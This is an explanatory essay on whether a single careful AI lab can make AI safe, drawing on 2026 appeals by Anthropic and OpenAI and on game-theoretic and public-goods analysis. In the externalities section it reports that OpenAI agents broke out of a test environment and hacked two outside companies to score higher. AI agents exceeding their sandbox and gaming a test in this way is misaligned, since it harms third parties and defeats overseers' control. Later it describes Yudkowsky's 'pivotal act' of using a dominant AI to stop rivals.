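# Can one AI lab secure a good outcome? Individual and collective responsibility for AI safety

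## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop. Several companies, known as labs or frontier developers, now train systems at or near the highest current level of capability. The labs compete for customers, staff and investors. They disagree with one another and with their critics about whether one careful lab can secure a safe outcome, or whether safety depends on what all the labs do and what governments require of them.

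On 30 November 2026 the heads of two rival labs addressed that question within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked Congress for a federal law that would bind every frontier developer, with provisions ranging from compulsory risk assessments to limits on the pace of development. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for safety standards that all labs would share. Both companies had already slowed their own work. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam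 Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, read the two appeals as an admission that the builders trust neither themselves nor each other in an unregulated race. They also quoted a White House adviser, David Sacks, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow, not start-ups.

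Both appeals rest on the premise that one lab's good conduct is not enough. Yet in the same essay Amodei defends the idea on which he founded Anthropic, that a single company could, by building carefully and setting an example, make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. Whether these positions contradict each other depends on what "responsible" and "secure" mean, and on who else is competing to build AI.

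### Who the labs are

The best-known American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu train their own large models.

No AI lab is clearly ahead. In November 2026, three tests each had a different leader. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, in the ranking for 16 to 22 November published in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken the same Gemini model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on their own benchmark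 of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. The three companies had released these models within about ten days of one another, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

It is harder to judge how far behind the Chinese labs are. On Arena's overall list, the highest-placed Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1,488 points, against 1,527 for the leader. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader in only about 56 of 100 comparisons. But Arena records what users like, as IT之家 warns, and votes on everyday questions can hide a larger gap on hard tasks.

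So many companies can do this partly because a rival has several ways to catch up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists the measures that Amodei wants the United States to take against China, each of which targets one of these ways. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft, and act against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Catching up is easier still inside the United States, where labs can buy the same chips and recruit from the same pool of researchers. American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", Amodei writes in his essay, quoted in The Business Times.

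The labs also differ in how they release their models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. A lab that keeps its weights closed lets customers use the model only through a service, so it can watch for misuse, add a filter or shut off an account. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, including by removing its safeguards, and the lab cannot take it back. The divide between open and closed models only roughly follows national borders. Among Chinese labs, Baidu published the weights of a new model in November, while Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

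### Two senses of "responsible", two readings of "secure"

Responsibility for road safety can mean being answerable for a result or being able to bring one about. A motorist who brakes too late is answerable for the crash, but even the most careful motorist cannot make the motorway safe alone.

People who write about AI use "responsibility" in both senses, often without saying which. When OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes responsibility for advancing safety as "a collective effort", it is talking about a task and who can carry it out. Amodei is talking about who pays for harm when he holds that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause even if they comply with every new rule, a point InfoCom also reports. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that safety needs broad cooperation, but that treating it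 as a shared task must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have far more power over the result than anyone else.

A lab can be responsible in one of these two senses without being responsible in the other. A small lab may have no power to make AI safe overall and still owe a great deal to the people its own system injures. If a large lab keeps a useful safety method to itself and a rival then has an accident, the large lab may have had the power to prevent it, though most people would hold the rival accountable first.

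"Secure" also has two meanings. To secure a good outcome can mean to guarantee it or to make it more likely. Seat belts, for example, save many lives without guaranteeing anyone's survival. Amodei clearly intends the weaker meaning when he writes that developers can never bring the risks of AI to zero but can, with the right choices, "make them very small".

An example with invented numbers shows how people talk past each other on this question. Suppose five labs each have a 10 per cent chance, over some period, of losing control of a system in a way that hurts everyone, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one lab fails is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If one lab becomes very careful and cuts its own chance to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 1 − (0.99 × 0.9⁴), or about 35 per cent.

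One observer points to the 35 per cent that remains and says that a single lab cannot secure a good outcome. Another points to the six-point reduction and says that it can. They do not disagree about any fact. The word "responsible" adds to the confusion. The first observer says that the careful lab "isn't responsible for" the safety of AI as a whole, meaning only that it cannot deliver that safety alone. The second hears an excuse that would let a lab blame the other four even if its own system had got loose.

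These figures hold only if the careful lab has no effect on its rivals. If its methods spread, and each of the other four drops from 10 per cent to 5, the overall chance falls to about 19 per cent. If instead its success intensifies the race, and each of the four rises from 10 per cent to 12, the overall chance climbs back to nearly 41 per cent, which cancels almost all the benefit of the careful lab's work. Most of the serious disagreement about a single lab's influence is over which of these happens.

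Amodei's two claims are also compatible, because the first is about odds and the second is about a guarantee. He says that one company can lower the overall risk, and adds, in a line that VandeHei and Allen quote, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

### Terms from economics and risk policy

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning makes money while keeping its neighbours awake. An OpenAI test similarly harmed outsiders. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on the test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety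 slowdown*. Externalities can also be beneficial. A lab that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Blomquist and colleagues give this as a reason to expect that a market left alone will supply too little safety.

A collective action problem arises when each party does better by acting for itself, though all would do better if all held back. At a concert, for example, one person stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and eventually everyone is standing with the same view as before. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that describes the labs as being in this position, with "intense competitive pressure" keeping any individual lab from slowing down alone. Axios likened the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting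 whatever the other does.

Still, one member of a group can sometimes solve a collective action problem alone, because it has so much at stake that the shared benefit is worth supplying without help. A company that owns most of the ships in a harbour, for example, will build a lighthouse even if the fishermen contribute nothing. Blomquist and colleagues call such actors a "privileged group", a term they take from the economist Mancur Olson. They have states in mind, and they caution that a great power acting alone may also make the race worse.

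A public good, such as a lighthouse, is open to everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Public goods differ in how individual contributions add up, and in 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer named two extreme cases, weakest-link and best-shot goods. Let x₁ to xₙ be the efforts of n contributors. An ordinary public good, such as money in a charity's collecting tin, depends on the sum of the efforts. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort, min(x₁, …, xₙ). If each household along a river builds its own stretch of flood wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, so building another stretch higher gives no extra protection. A best-shot good depends on the largest effort, max(x₁, …, xₙ). Once one laboratory has found a cure for a disease, the failures of other laboratories no longer matter.

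AI safety could be like a flood wall, which is only as good as its lowest stretch, or like a cure, which only one lab needs to find. Amodei has made claims that fit each. According to InfoCom, he argues that a single company's retreat from its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public, which fits the flood wall. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, which fits the cure. Both claims may be right, because "safety" covers many goods, and the labs' efforts need not combine in the same way for each. For example, a method for detecting deception in a model could protect everyone once a single lab has found and shared it, while keeping dangerous weights from thieves takes effort from every lab that has them.

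The risk from one lab can be measured in absolute or marginal terms. Absolute risk is the chance of harm from the lab's own systems, whatever other labs do. Marginal risk is the harm those systems add to what would happen anyway. If two neighbouring shops sell fireworks to teenagers, the absolute risk from one shop is the chance that its fireworks injure someone. Its marginal risk may be close to zero, because a teenager it turns away can buy the same fireworks next door. Marginal risk is useful for working out what a lab can change, and absolute risk for deciding what it must answer for. Estimating marginal risk requires guessing what rivals would have done. And if both shopkeepers consider only marginal risk, each can conclude that he adds almost no harm, even though many teenagers are injured by the fireworks they sell.

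A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will have in place at which level of capability. Like a building site's rule on the wind speed at which a crane must stop, it is written in advance so that nobody has to argue about the limit under deadline pressure. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company wrote a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its own alongside it. Knowing what a lab has committed to therefore requires checking which document it actually follows.

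### Four positions and five questions

Some people see safety as a joint task for the industry, because they think no lab can supply it alone, so the labs must agree on common standards and hold back together. Others want a careful lab in the lead, because they think it can lower the risk for everyone through its discoveries, its example and the time its lead gives it. A third group thinks each lab has a duty to answer for the systems it builds, whatever its rivals are doing. A fourth wants rules and protection from outside, because they think the labs should not set the terms of a race they are in. Karpf (2026) makes that objection to Amodei by name in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Representative Greg Casar wants Congress to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

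Many people hold more than one of these views, Amodei among them. Where they part, they part largely over five questions of fact:

- Does the outcome depend on the most careless lab or on the most careful one? If one reckless developer can undo everyone else's work, a careful leader is a poor plan by itself.
- How long does a lead last, and how much safety does it buy? A lead is the time by which one lab's best system is ahead of its nearest rival's. Six weeks of extra testing is worth a lot if testing finds the faults, and very little if the faults need years of research.
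- Do a lab's own promises survive competition? Anyone who relies on labs to police themselves needs the answer to be yes, at least for the promises that cost money.
- Do one lab's good practices spread to its rivals, and do they spread faster than the pressure to cut corners?
- Can rival labs coordinate at all, across companies that want each other's customers and two governments that distrust each other?

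## The case that safety is a joint task for the industry

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that even labs that sincerely want to build safe systems may do too little about safety because each fears losing to the others. All three worked at OpenAI, which still takes this view. In September 2026 it wrote that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough" and that the labs need shared standards, including on when to slow down or stop.

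Askell and colleagues explain why companies' ordinary reasons for selling safe products may be too weak in the case of AI. Their argument does not assume that anyone is greedy or reckless.

### Why labs that want safety may still skimp on it

In most industries, a company has selfish reasons to make its products safe. Customers avoid a product they know to be dangerous, or pay less for it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of a car without working brakes, which people would not pay much for. People injured by a product sue the company, and regulators impose fines or write stricter rules for the whole industry.

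Askell and colleagues think AI companies face the same pressures, but more weakly. Buyers of an AI system are poorly placed to judge its safety, much as airline passengers cannot judge the software that flies the plane. The lab may not know how safe its system is either, since nobody can fully explain a large neural network's decisions or test every input it might receive. An overconfident lab will then spend too little on safety without meaning to. Regulators may also lack the knowledge to judge a system, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Courts can take from a company only what it owns, so a lab that would go bankrupt in a moderate disaster has no further financial reason to prevent one ten times as bad.

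Some of the harm is also an externality. Car buyers will pay extra for their own safety but rarely for a stranger's, so a carmaker earns little by protecting the stranger.

Competition gives AI labs a reason to cut safety testing. Testing a system properly takes time, and a lab that is first to market can win customers who will find switching inconvenient, and can secure chips, data and researchers before they become scarce. When one lab cuts its testing to move faster, it improves its own expected position and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut testing too. If they all do so, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems.

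Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies pay for much of the harm that a bad drug does. This limits how much safety the companies can give up to compete. In 2019, very little regulation applied specifically to AI, so AI companies faced hardly any such limit.

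The argument depends on speed being valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because a company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and see what customers want, and some economists think latecomers usually do better. They describe their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. But the labs seem to think timing matters, judging by how closely their November releases followed one another.

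### Two labs, two choices

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trap. Two labs must each decide whether to be careful, finishing the safety work even if it delays a release, or to go fast. The numbers represent everything a lab cares about, including profit, reputation and avoiding disaster. This table shows the payoffs for one lab, and its rival faces the same ones.

| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
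|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab goes fast** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival is careful, the lab gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, the lab gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because going fast is better for each lab whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful.

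Here, a lab does better by rushing even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. Let p be the probability the lab assigns to its rival being careful. On average, care is worth 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p points, and speed is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p points. Speed is therefore worth one point more whatever p is.

Suppose instead that going fast alone is risky for the lab that does it. A catastrophe might kill its own customers or lead a government to shut it down. Its payoff then falls from 4 to 2, while the other payoffs stay the same. If the rival is careful, a lab now gets 3 from being careful and 2 from going fast. If the rival goes fast, the lab still gets 1 from going fast and 0 from being careful. Each lab does best by matching the other, and both would rather be careful together than fast together. This is an assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a story in which two hunters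 can bring down a stag together but only a hare alone.

In the assurance game, a lab's better choice depends on p, the chance it gives its rival of being careful. Care is still worth 3p, but speed is now worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Care is therefore better when 3p > 1 + p, or p > ½. A lab that puts its rival's chance of being careful at 60 per cent expects 1.8 from care and 1.6 from speed, so it chooses care. At 40 per cent it expects 1.2 from care and 1.4 from speed, so it rushes. Two labs that would both much rather be careful can therefore end up racing only because each doubts that the other will be careful.

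Altman and Brockman's appeal of 30 November makes most sense as a worry of this kind. According to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*, they want common standards because otherwise a single company would have to make decisions that could put it at a disadvantage. A believable standard might be enough if the labs are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each lab would sign the standard and then break it unless someone punished the breach.

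It is hard to tell which game the labs are playing. A lab in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never slow down alone, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 before any binding agreement existed. That is some evidence for the more hopeful game, though not very strong, because a pause of a few weeks after agents have hacked outside companies may simply be good business.

### Five ways to make care pay

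Askell and colleagues state the condition in general form. Call the payoff a when both labs are careful, b for the lone careful lab, c for the lone fast lab and d when both are fast. Care is the better choice when pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d. In an assurance game, where a is larger than c and d is larger than b, this rearranges to:

p > (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)]

With the numbers above, that is 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. The paper's five factors come from the four payoffs and one probability in the condition. This table shows how each would affect the assurance game.

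| Factor | Change in the example | Care pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p itself rises | ½, as before |
| Shared upside | Both careful: 3 becomes 4 | ⅓ |
| Low exposure | Lone careful lab: 0 becomes 0.5 | ⅓ |
| Low advantage | Lone fast lab: 2 becomes 1 | ⅓ |
| Shared downside | Both fast: 1 becomes 0.5 | ⅓ |

Labs can build trust by publishing what they spend on safety, publicly committing to a high standard, and developing safety benchmarks together. Good habits benefit the whole industry, for example by reducing accidents and misuse.

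Exposure is what a careful lab stands to lose if its rival is careless. OpenAI illustrates low exposure with an EU directive that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. A manufacturer that complied had little to lose if a competitor did not, because the competitor could not sell in the EU.

Companies have little reason to break a shared standard when they gain nothing by it. A non-standard USB plug, for example, would fit hardly any devices. But an AI model that has skipped its safety tests still works with other products, and it reaches customers sooner. Lawmakers therefore have to penalize skipping the tests, or customers have to refuse to buy untested models. This is harder when competition is close, because a small cut in testing can then change which company comes first.

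Shared downside is the harm that everyone suffers if nobody is careful. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the reputation of every company in the American nuclear industry. In response, the industry set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry.

Frightening the labs about a joint catastrophe may not help. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab that rushes alone gets 4. If two rushing labs would bring on a disaster worth −1 to each, a lab should be careful when its rival rushes, since 0 is better than −1, but it should still rush when its rival is careful, since 4 is better than 3. Each lab wants to do the opposite of the other, so the more it trusts its rival to be careful, the more it is tempted to rush. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that trust has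 this effect in "anti-coordination" games. For fear to make the labs careful, each must expect to lose by rushing alone, as well as when they all rush.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Labs release model after model, so a lab that is cheated this year can retaliate next year. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma, with its original numbers, lasts ten rounds on average, and nobody knows which round will be the last. The rival is careful until the lab first rushes, and rushes in every round after that. If the lab stays careful, it gets 3 points a round, or 30 on average. If it rushes from the start, it gets 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 13 on average. Against a rival that always rushes, a lab that is careful in the first round and then rushes gets 9, compared with 10 for rushing from the start. Starting out careful therefore risks 1 point for a chance to gain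 17, which is worthwhile if the chance of a cooperative rival is better than one in 18.

This works only if each lab can see what the other has done, and if there are later rounds in which to punish a lab that didn't cooperate. Askell and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement. They add that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, which removes much of the reason to cooperate. A lab that expects the next model or two to settle the race has little to fear from retaliation afterwards. The worry about rapid progress has grown since 2019. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei wants to slow down now mainly because AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors.

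### The four strategies

The paper ends with four steps that labs and others could take immediately. One is to spread accurate beliefs about the risks and about how much the labs' interests overlap. A worry that every lab holds privately does little good until each lab knows that the others share it. The 2026 petition by lab employees may have helped by showing people in each company that people in the others felt the same pressure.

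Labs can also collaborate on research that everyone could use, such as common benchmarks, datasets for safety research and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified.

Labs could also open more of their work to outsiders. They might explain why they released or held back a model, let visitors in, or pay people who find faults. Askell and colleagues suggest that labs open up gradually and in turn, so that no lab has much to gain by cheating at any one step. They do not recommend complete openness, which would expose private data and systems that are easy to misuse.

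Finally, people can reward high standards and punish low ones, for example through praise and criticism, customers' choices, legal penalties or early access to the newest computing hardware.

Much of this works by building trust, which helps in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where someone has to change the payoffs. Experience in other industries also suggests that trust is not enough. Researchers generally consider Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme, less successful than the nuclear industry's INPO. Askell and colleagues suggest that one reason is INPO's agreement with a government body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. This comparison is limited evidence, since it covers only two programmes.

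### Safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues (2025), from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and about a dozen other institutions, give another argument for joint responsibility. They describe a free-rider problem, in which a company, research institute or country can benefit from other people's safety work without contributing to it. For example, a lab that expects a competitor to publish a good test for deception may decide to wait for it, and if every lab does the same, nobody writes the test.

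Free-riding can happen even when no lab is in a hurry, so it needs a different remedy from racing. A lab that is racing skips tests on its own model, and a rule requiring every lab to run them would fix that. When labs free-ride, nobody writes the tools they would all share. A testing rule would not pay for those tools, but joint funding might.

Blomquist and colleagues also see a prisoner's dilemma between states. A government may hesitate to spend heavily on safety if it fears that a rival is putting the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage.

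Some safety work is hard to share because it also makes models more capable. A lab can give away a monitoring tool, a testing protocol or an incident response plan without making anyone's model more powerful. But work on reliability and on alignment, which aims to make a system pursue what its developers intend, often makes the system more useful too. A lab may therefore have security reasons for keeping such work to itself. It may also present an ordinary product improvement as a contribution to safety, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". They add that if everyone expects a company to give its safety research away, the company has less reason to fund it.

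They conclude that the remedy should fit the particular safety task. A lab can write an incident plan without a treaty, so negotiating one for that purpose would waste time. Pressing companies one by one for something that only governments can arrange together would be just as wasteful.

Blomquist and colleagues warn about the accountability of the leading labs and states, since a duty that falls on all humanity may give them a weaker moral reason to act. They mention a precedent from climate policy, the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a task but have different obligations. They also favour starting with national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear power, aviation and food, partly because this makes it clearer who has to do what.

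### Objections and replies

The "collective effort" that OpenAI speaks of does not oblige anyone in particular to do anything by a particular date, which is a common problem with shared jobs. But labs can agree on who does what and when. In the two-lab example, each lab cooperates by doing something to its own system, so an inspector could check the labs one at a time. A lab that skips its part also remains answerable for what follows. This reply works well for testing and security, but less well for shared research, where nobody has yet divided up the work.

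Other critics think cooperation would work, but for the labs' benefit. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company for agreeing to slow development. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, they accept that any one company may decide on its own to slow down, but object to rivals deciding it together, which they say would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" and give customers less for their money. Writers with quite different politics share this suspicion. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the big labs' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects, much as David Sacks did, that Amodei's rules would shut out start-ups.

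Askell and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that a price war is also a collective action problem, but it benefits customers, so companies' wish to escape competition is not by itself a reason to help them. Cooperation deserves support when competition is hurting outsiders. They also insist that labs can agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes the same division, with a government supervisor overseeing the labs. The labs would share safety information but not prices or business plans. American stockbrokers already follow an industry-developed code that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees, and electricity companies have a similar arrangement for preventing blackouts.

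That is a good answer for tests and incident reports, but a weaker one for agreements to slow down. Carmakers who agree on a brake test can still compete to build the fastest car, whereas labs that agree to limit capability gains are limiting the main thing they compete on. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output. The 2026 proposals go further than the cooperation that Askell and colleagues defended in 2019, and the 2019 defence does not automatically cover them.

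A lab can also use this argument as an excuse, claiming it would be careful if the others were. A rough test of its sincerity is whether it welcomes a rule that binds every lab, itself included. A lab that is truly caught in the prisoner's dilemma should, because it prefers everyone being careful (a payoff of 3) to no one being careful (a payoff of 1). OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Altman said in September that the company would welcome consistent federal safety requirements and saw no need to wait for a legal exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But Punto Informatico noted that OpenAI's November appeal mentions neither laws nor government action, and that the company had announced more powerful models in the months after its pause. Even wholehearted support for a rule would not prove that a lab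 is sincere, because a large lab might like a rule for the burden it puts on small ones. The French lab Mistral accuses some of its bigger rivals of this.

A more basic doubt is whether the labs want extra safety at all. Askell and colleagues say only that they believe many do. Suppose instead that a lab gets 2 when both go fast and 1 when both are careful. Then the labs have no collective action problem, because they already have the outcome they prefer. The public bears the risk, and no amount of trust between the labs will change how they act. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that the industry's leaders admit the technology could be catastrophic even as they race to make it more powerful. That looks like hypocrisy, but people in a prisoner's dilemma would behave the same way, so we cannot tell from the leaders' behavior which explanation is true.

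Askell and colleagues reply that companies consist of people, most of whom do not want to harm anyone, and that treating companies as mere profit-seekers can help make them so. But their argument does not depend on good intentions. Even a purely selfish lab would rather all labs were careful than all labs raced, if one lab's disaster would bring lawsuits and bans on all of them.

Even with perfect cooperation, labs that cared only about money would spend too little on prevention. If a disaster would cost the labs $10 billion and everyone else $100 billion, the labs would spend as though only $10 billion were at stake.

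## The case for a careful lab in the lead

Labs can care about more than money. A lab that also counted the other $100 billion would spend far more on prevention than its rivals, and some people think such a lab should try to lead. They give three distinct reasons. A lab that is ahead can use the extra time to work on safety. Staff, customers and lawmakers pay attention to a leader, so its rivals may copy its practices. And the first lab to build a very capable system that is also safe might use it to protect everyone from unsafe ones.

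The arguments from time, influence and capability depend on different kinds of lead. Taking time for safety work uses up a lab's lead, which a lab that wants to influence others would rather keep. Using an AI system to stop everyone else's dangerous ones would take a much bigger lead than safety work or influence. Amodei relies mostly on the argument from influence, and he now wants far more time than one lab's lead could provide.

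### Spending a lead on safety

Suppose a lab is five months ahead of its nearest rival and finds a fault in its new model that will take three months to fix. It can fix the fault and still release two months before its rival. A lab with no lead would have to choose between releasing a faulty model and releasing second. But the repairs reduce the careful lab's lead to two months. If its next model also needs three months of repairs, the lab will release a month after its rival, unless it has worked faster than its rival in the meantime.

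Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is a small, real example of a lab choosing to slow down. No safety incident forced it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wanted better security for the new model's weights and better alignment, and he says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are so close together and are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

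A leading lab can also do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason for the company's existence. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and correct its own answers using a written list of principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from studying them. Anthropic argues that researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings or retrain it need to build their own rather than rent access to someone else's.

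In September 2026 Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", whereas studying the dangers of advanced AI in the 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

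No lab has a lead of a year or two, and Amodei expects to get that time from the labs slowing down together. A few weeks may be enough to fix a known security hole, but probably not to solve a research problem that nobody understands yet. Amodei's view that researchers can still learn a great deal from current models also weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for staying at the front. If he is right, a lab can do a lot of useful safety research before it trains its next model. It would still need to catch up eventually, because lessons from today's models may not apply to much stronger ones.

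### The race to the top

Amodei's main argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is that a careful lab can influence other companies. His November essay describes three ways this could happen. The lab could publish a technical safety method that other companies adopt. Its responsible practices could attract the best staff, which would push other companies to match those practices. And its detailed public analyses of risk could help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

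Amodei's best example comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some good practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail". He has sometimes seen customers and the media put similar pressure on those companies. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people pursuing their own interests in a market can benefit everyone without intending to.

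The mechanism makes sense, since good AI researchers are scarce and rivals want them badly. It should work better for cheap practices than for expensive ones. Suppose a rival loses five researchers a year because it lacks X, and values each of them at $10 million. The rival gains by adopting X if X costs less than $50 million a year. That might cover a published risk report or a team of outside testers, but it would not cover holding back a flagship model for six months, which could cost billions. Amodei doesn't say which practices X stood for, so we can't tell from his example whether hiring pressure has ever spread an expensive one.

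It is also his account of his own company's success. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise X whether or not it mattered to them, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about it. Even so, a safety practice can be useful when a lab adopts it for a mistaken reason. The public record is better evidence than recruiting stories of whether rivals have copied Anthropic's practices.

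By the Race to the Top, Amodei means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them. Many people take it to be a plan for winning the race, but he writes that it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He does think, however, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI before democracies do. That contest is between countries, but it gives an American lab a reason not to slow down too much, even if no American rival is close behind.

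He also admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years, with many mistakes, and has at times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead. In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front.

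Mowshowitz focuses on that footnote. By competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages other labs to race towards more powerful systems as well as better practices. If the good influence also works from second place, Anthropic could have much of the benefit without pushing the frontier forward. The value of dropping back depends on how much influence a lab would lose, and Amodei says only that the effect is weaker. The loss could be large, because the best researchers like to work on the best models. But a company famous for safety might keep attracting people who care about safety even if it were six months behind.

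One of Anthropic's company values, according to *Making AI systems you can rely on*, is to "ignite a race to the top on safety", so that developers must compete to build the safest systems. The same page describes the company as just one piece of a larger puzzle and safety as "our collective responsibility". A believer in the Race to the Top can therefore also see safety as a joint task, in which the careful lab's job is to get the others to do their part.

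### Using the first powerful system

A lab with no interest in persuading its rivals might hope to protect people from them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If a careful lab had such an advantage, it could in principle stop anyone else from building a dangerous system.

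Researchers call an action that would do this a pivotal act. According to Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, researchers now use the term for good events that secure a win or make one far more likely. The idea is most closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that if a careful lab safely builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), it must then use it to stop other groups from building an unsafe one. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Other groups would not be far behind, and if the careful lab merely behaved well, one of them would build an unsafe AGI soon afterwards, perhaps within six months. His example of how to prevent this is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which labs train AI. He adds that no weak,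 safe version of such an act exists, because anything powerful enough to stop every other project could also do terrible damage.

Yudkowsky is describing what a careful leader would have to do, and he doubts that one could do it. He thinks current techniques are not on course to produce a powerful AI that can be relied on even to leave most people alive, so his argument is hardly a recommendation for any existing lab.

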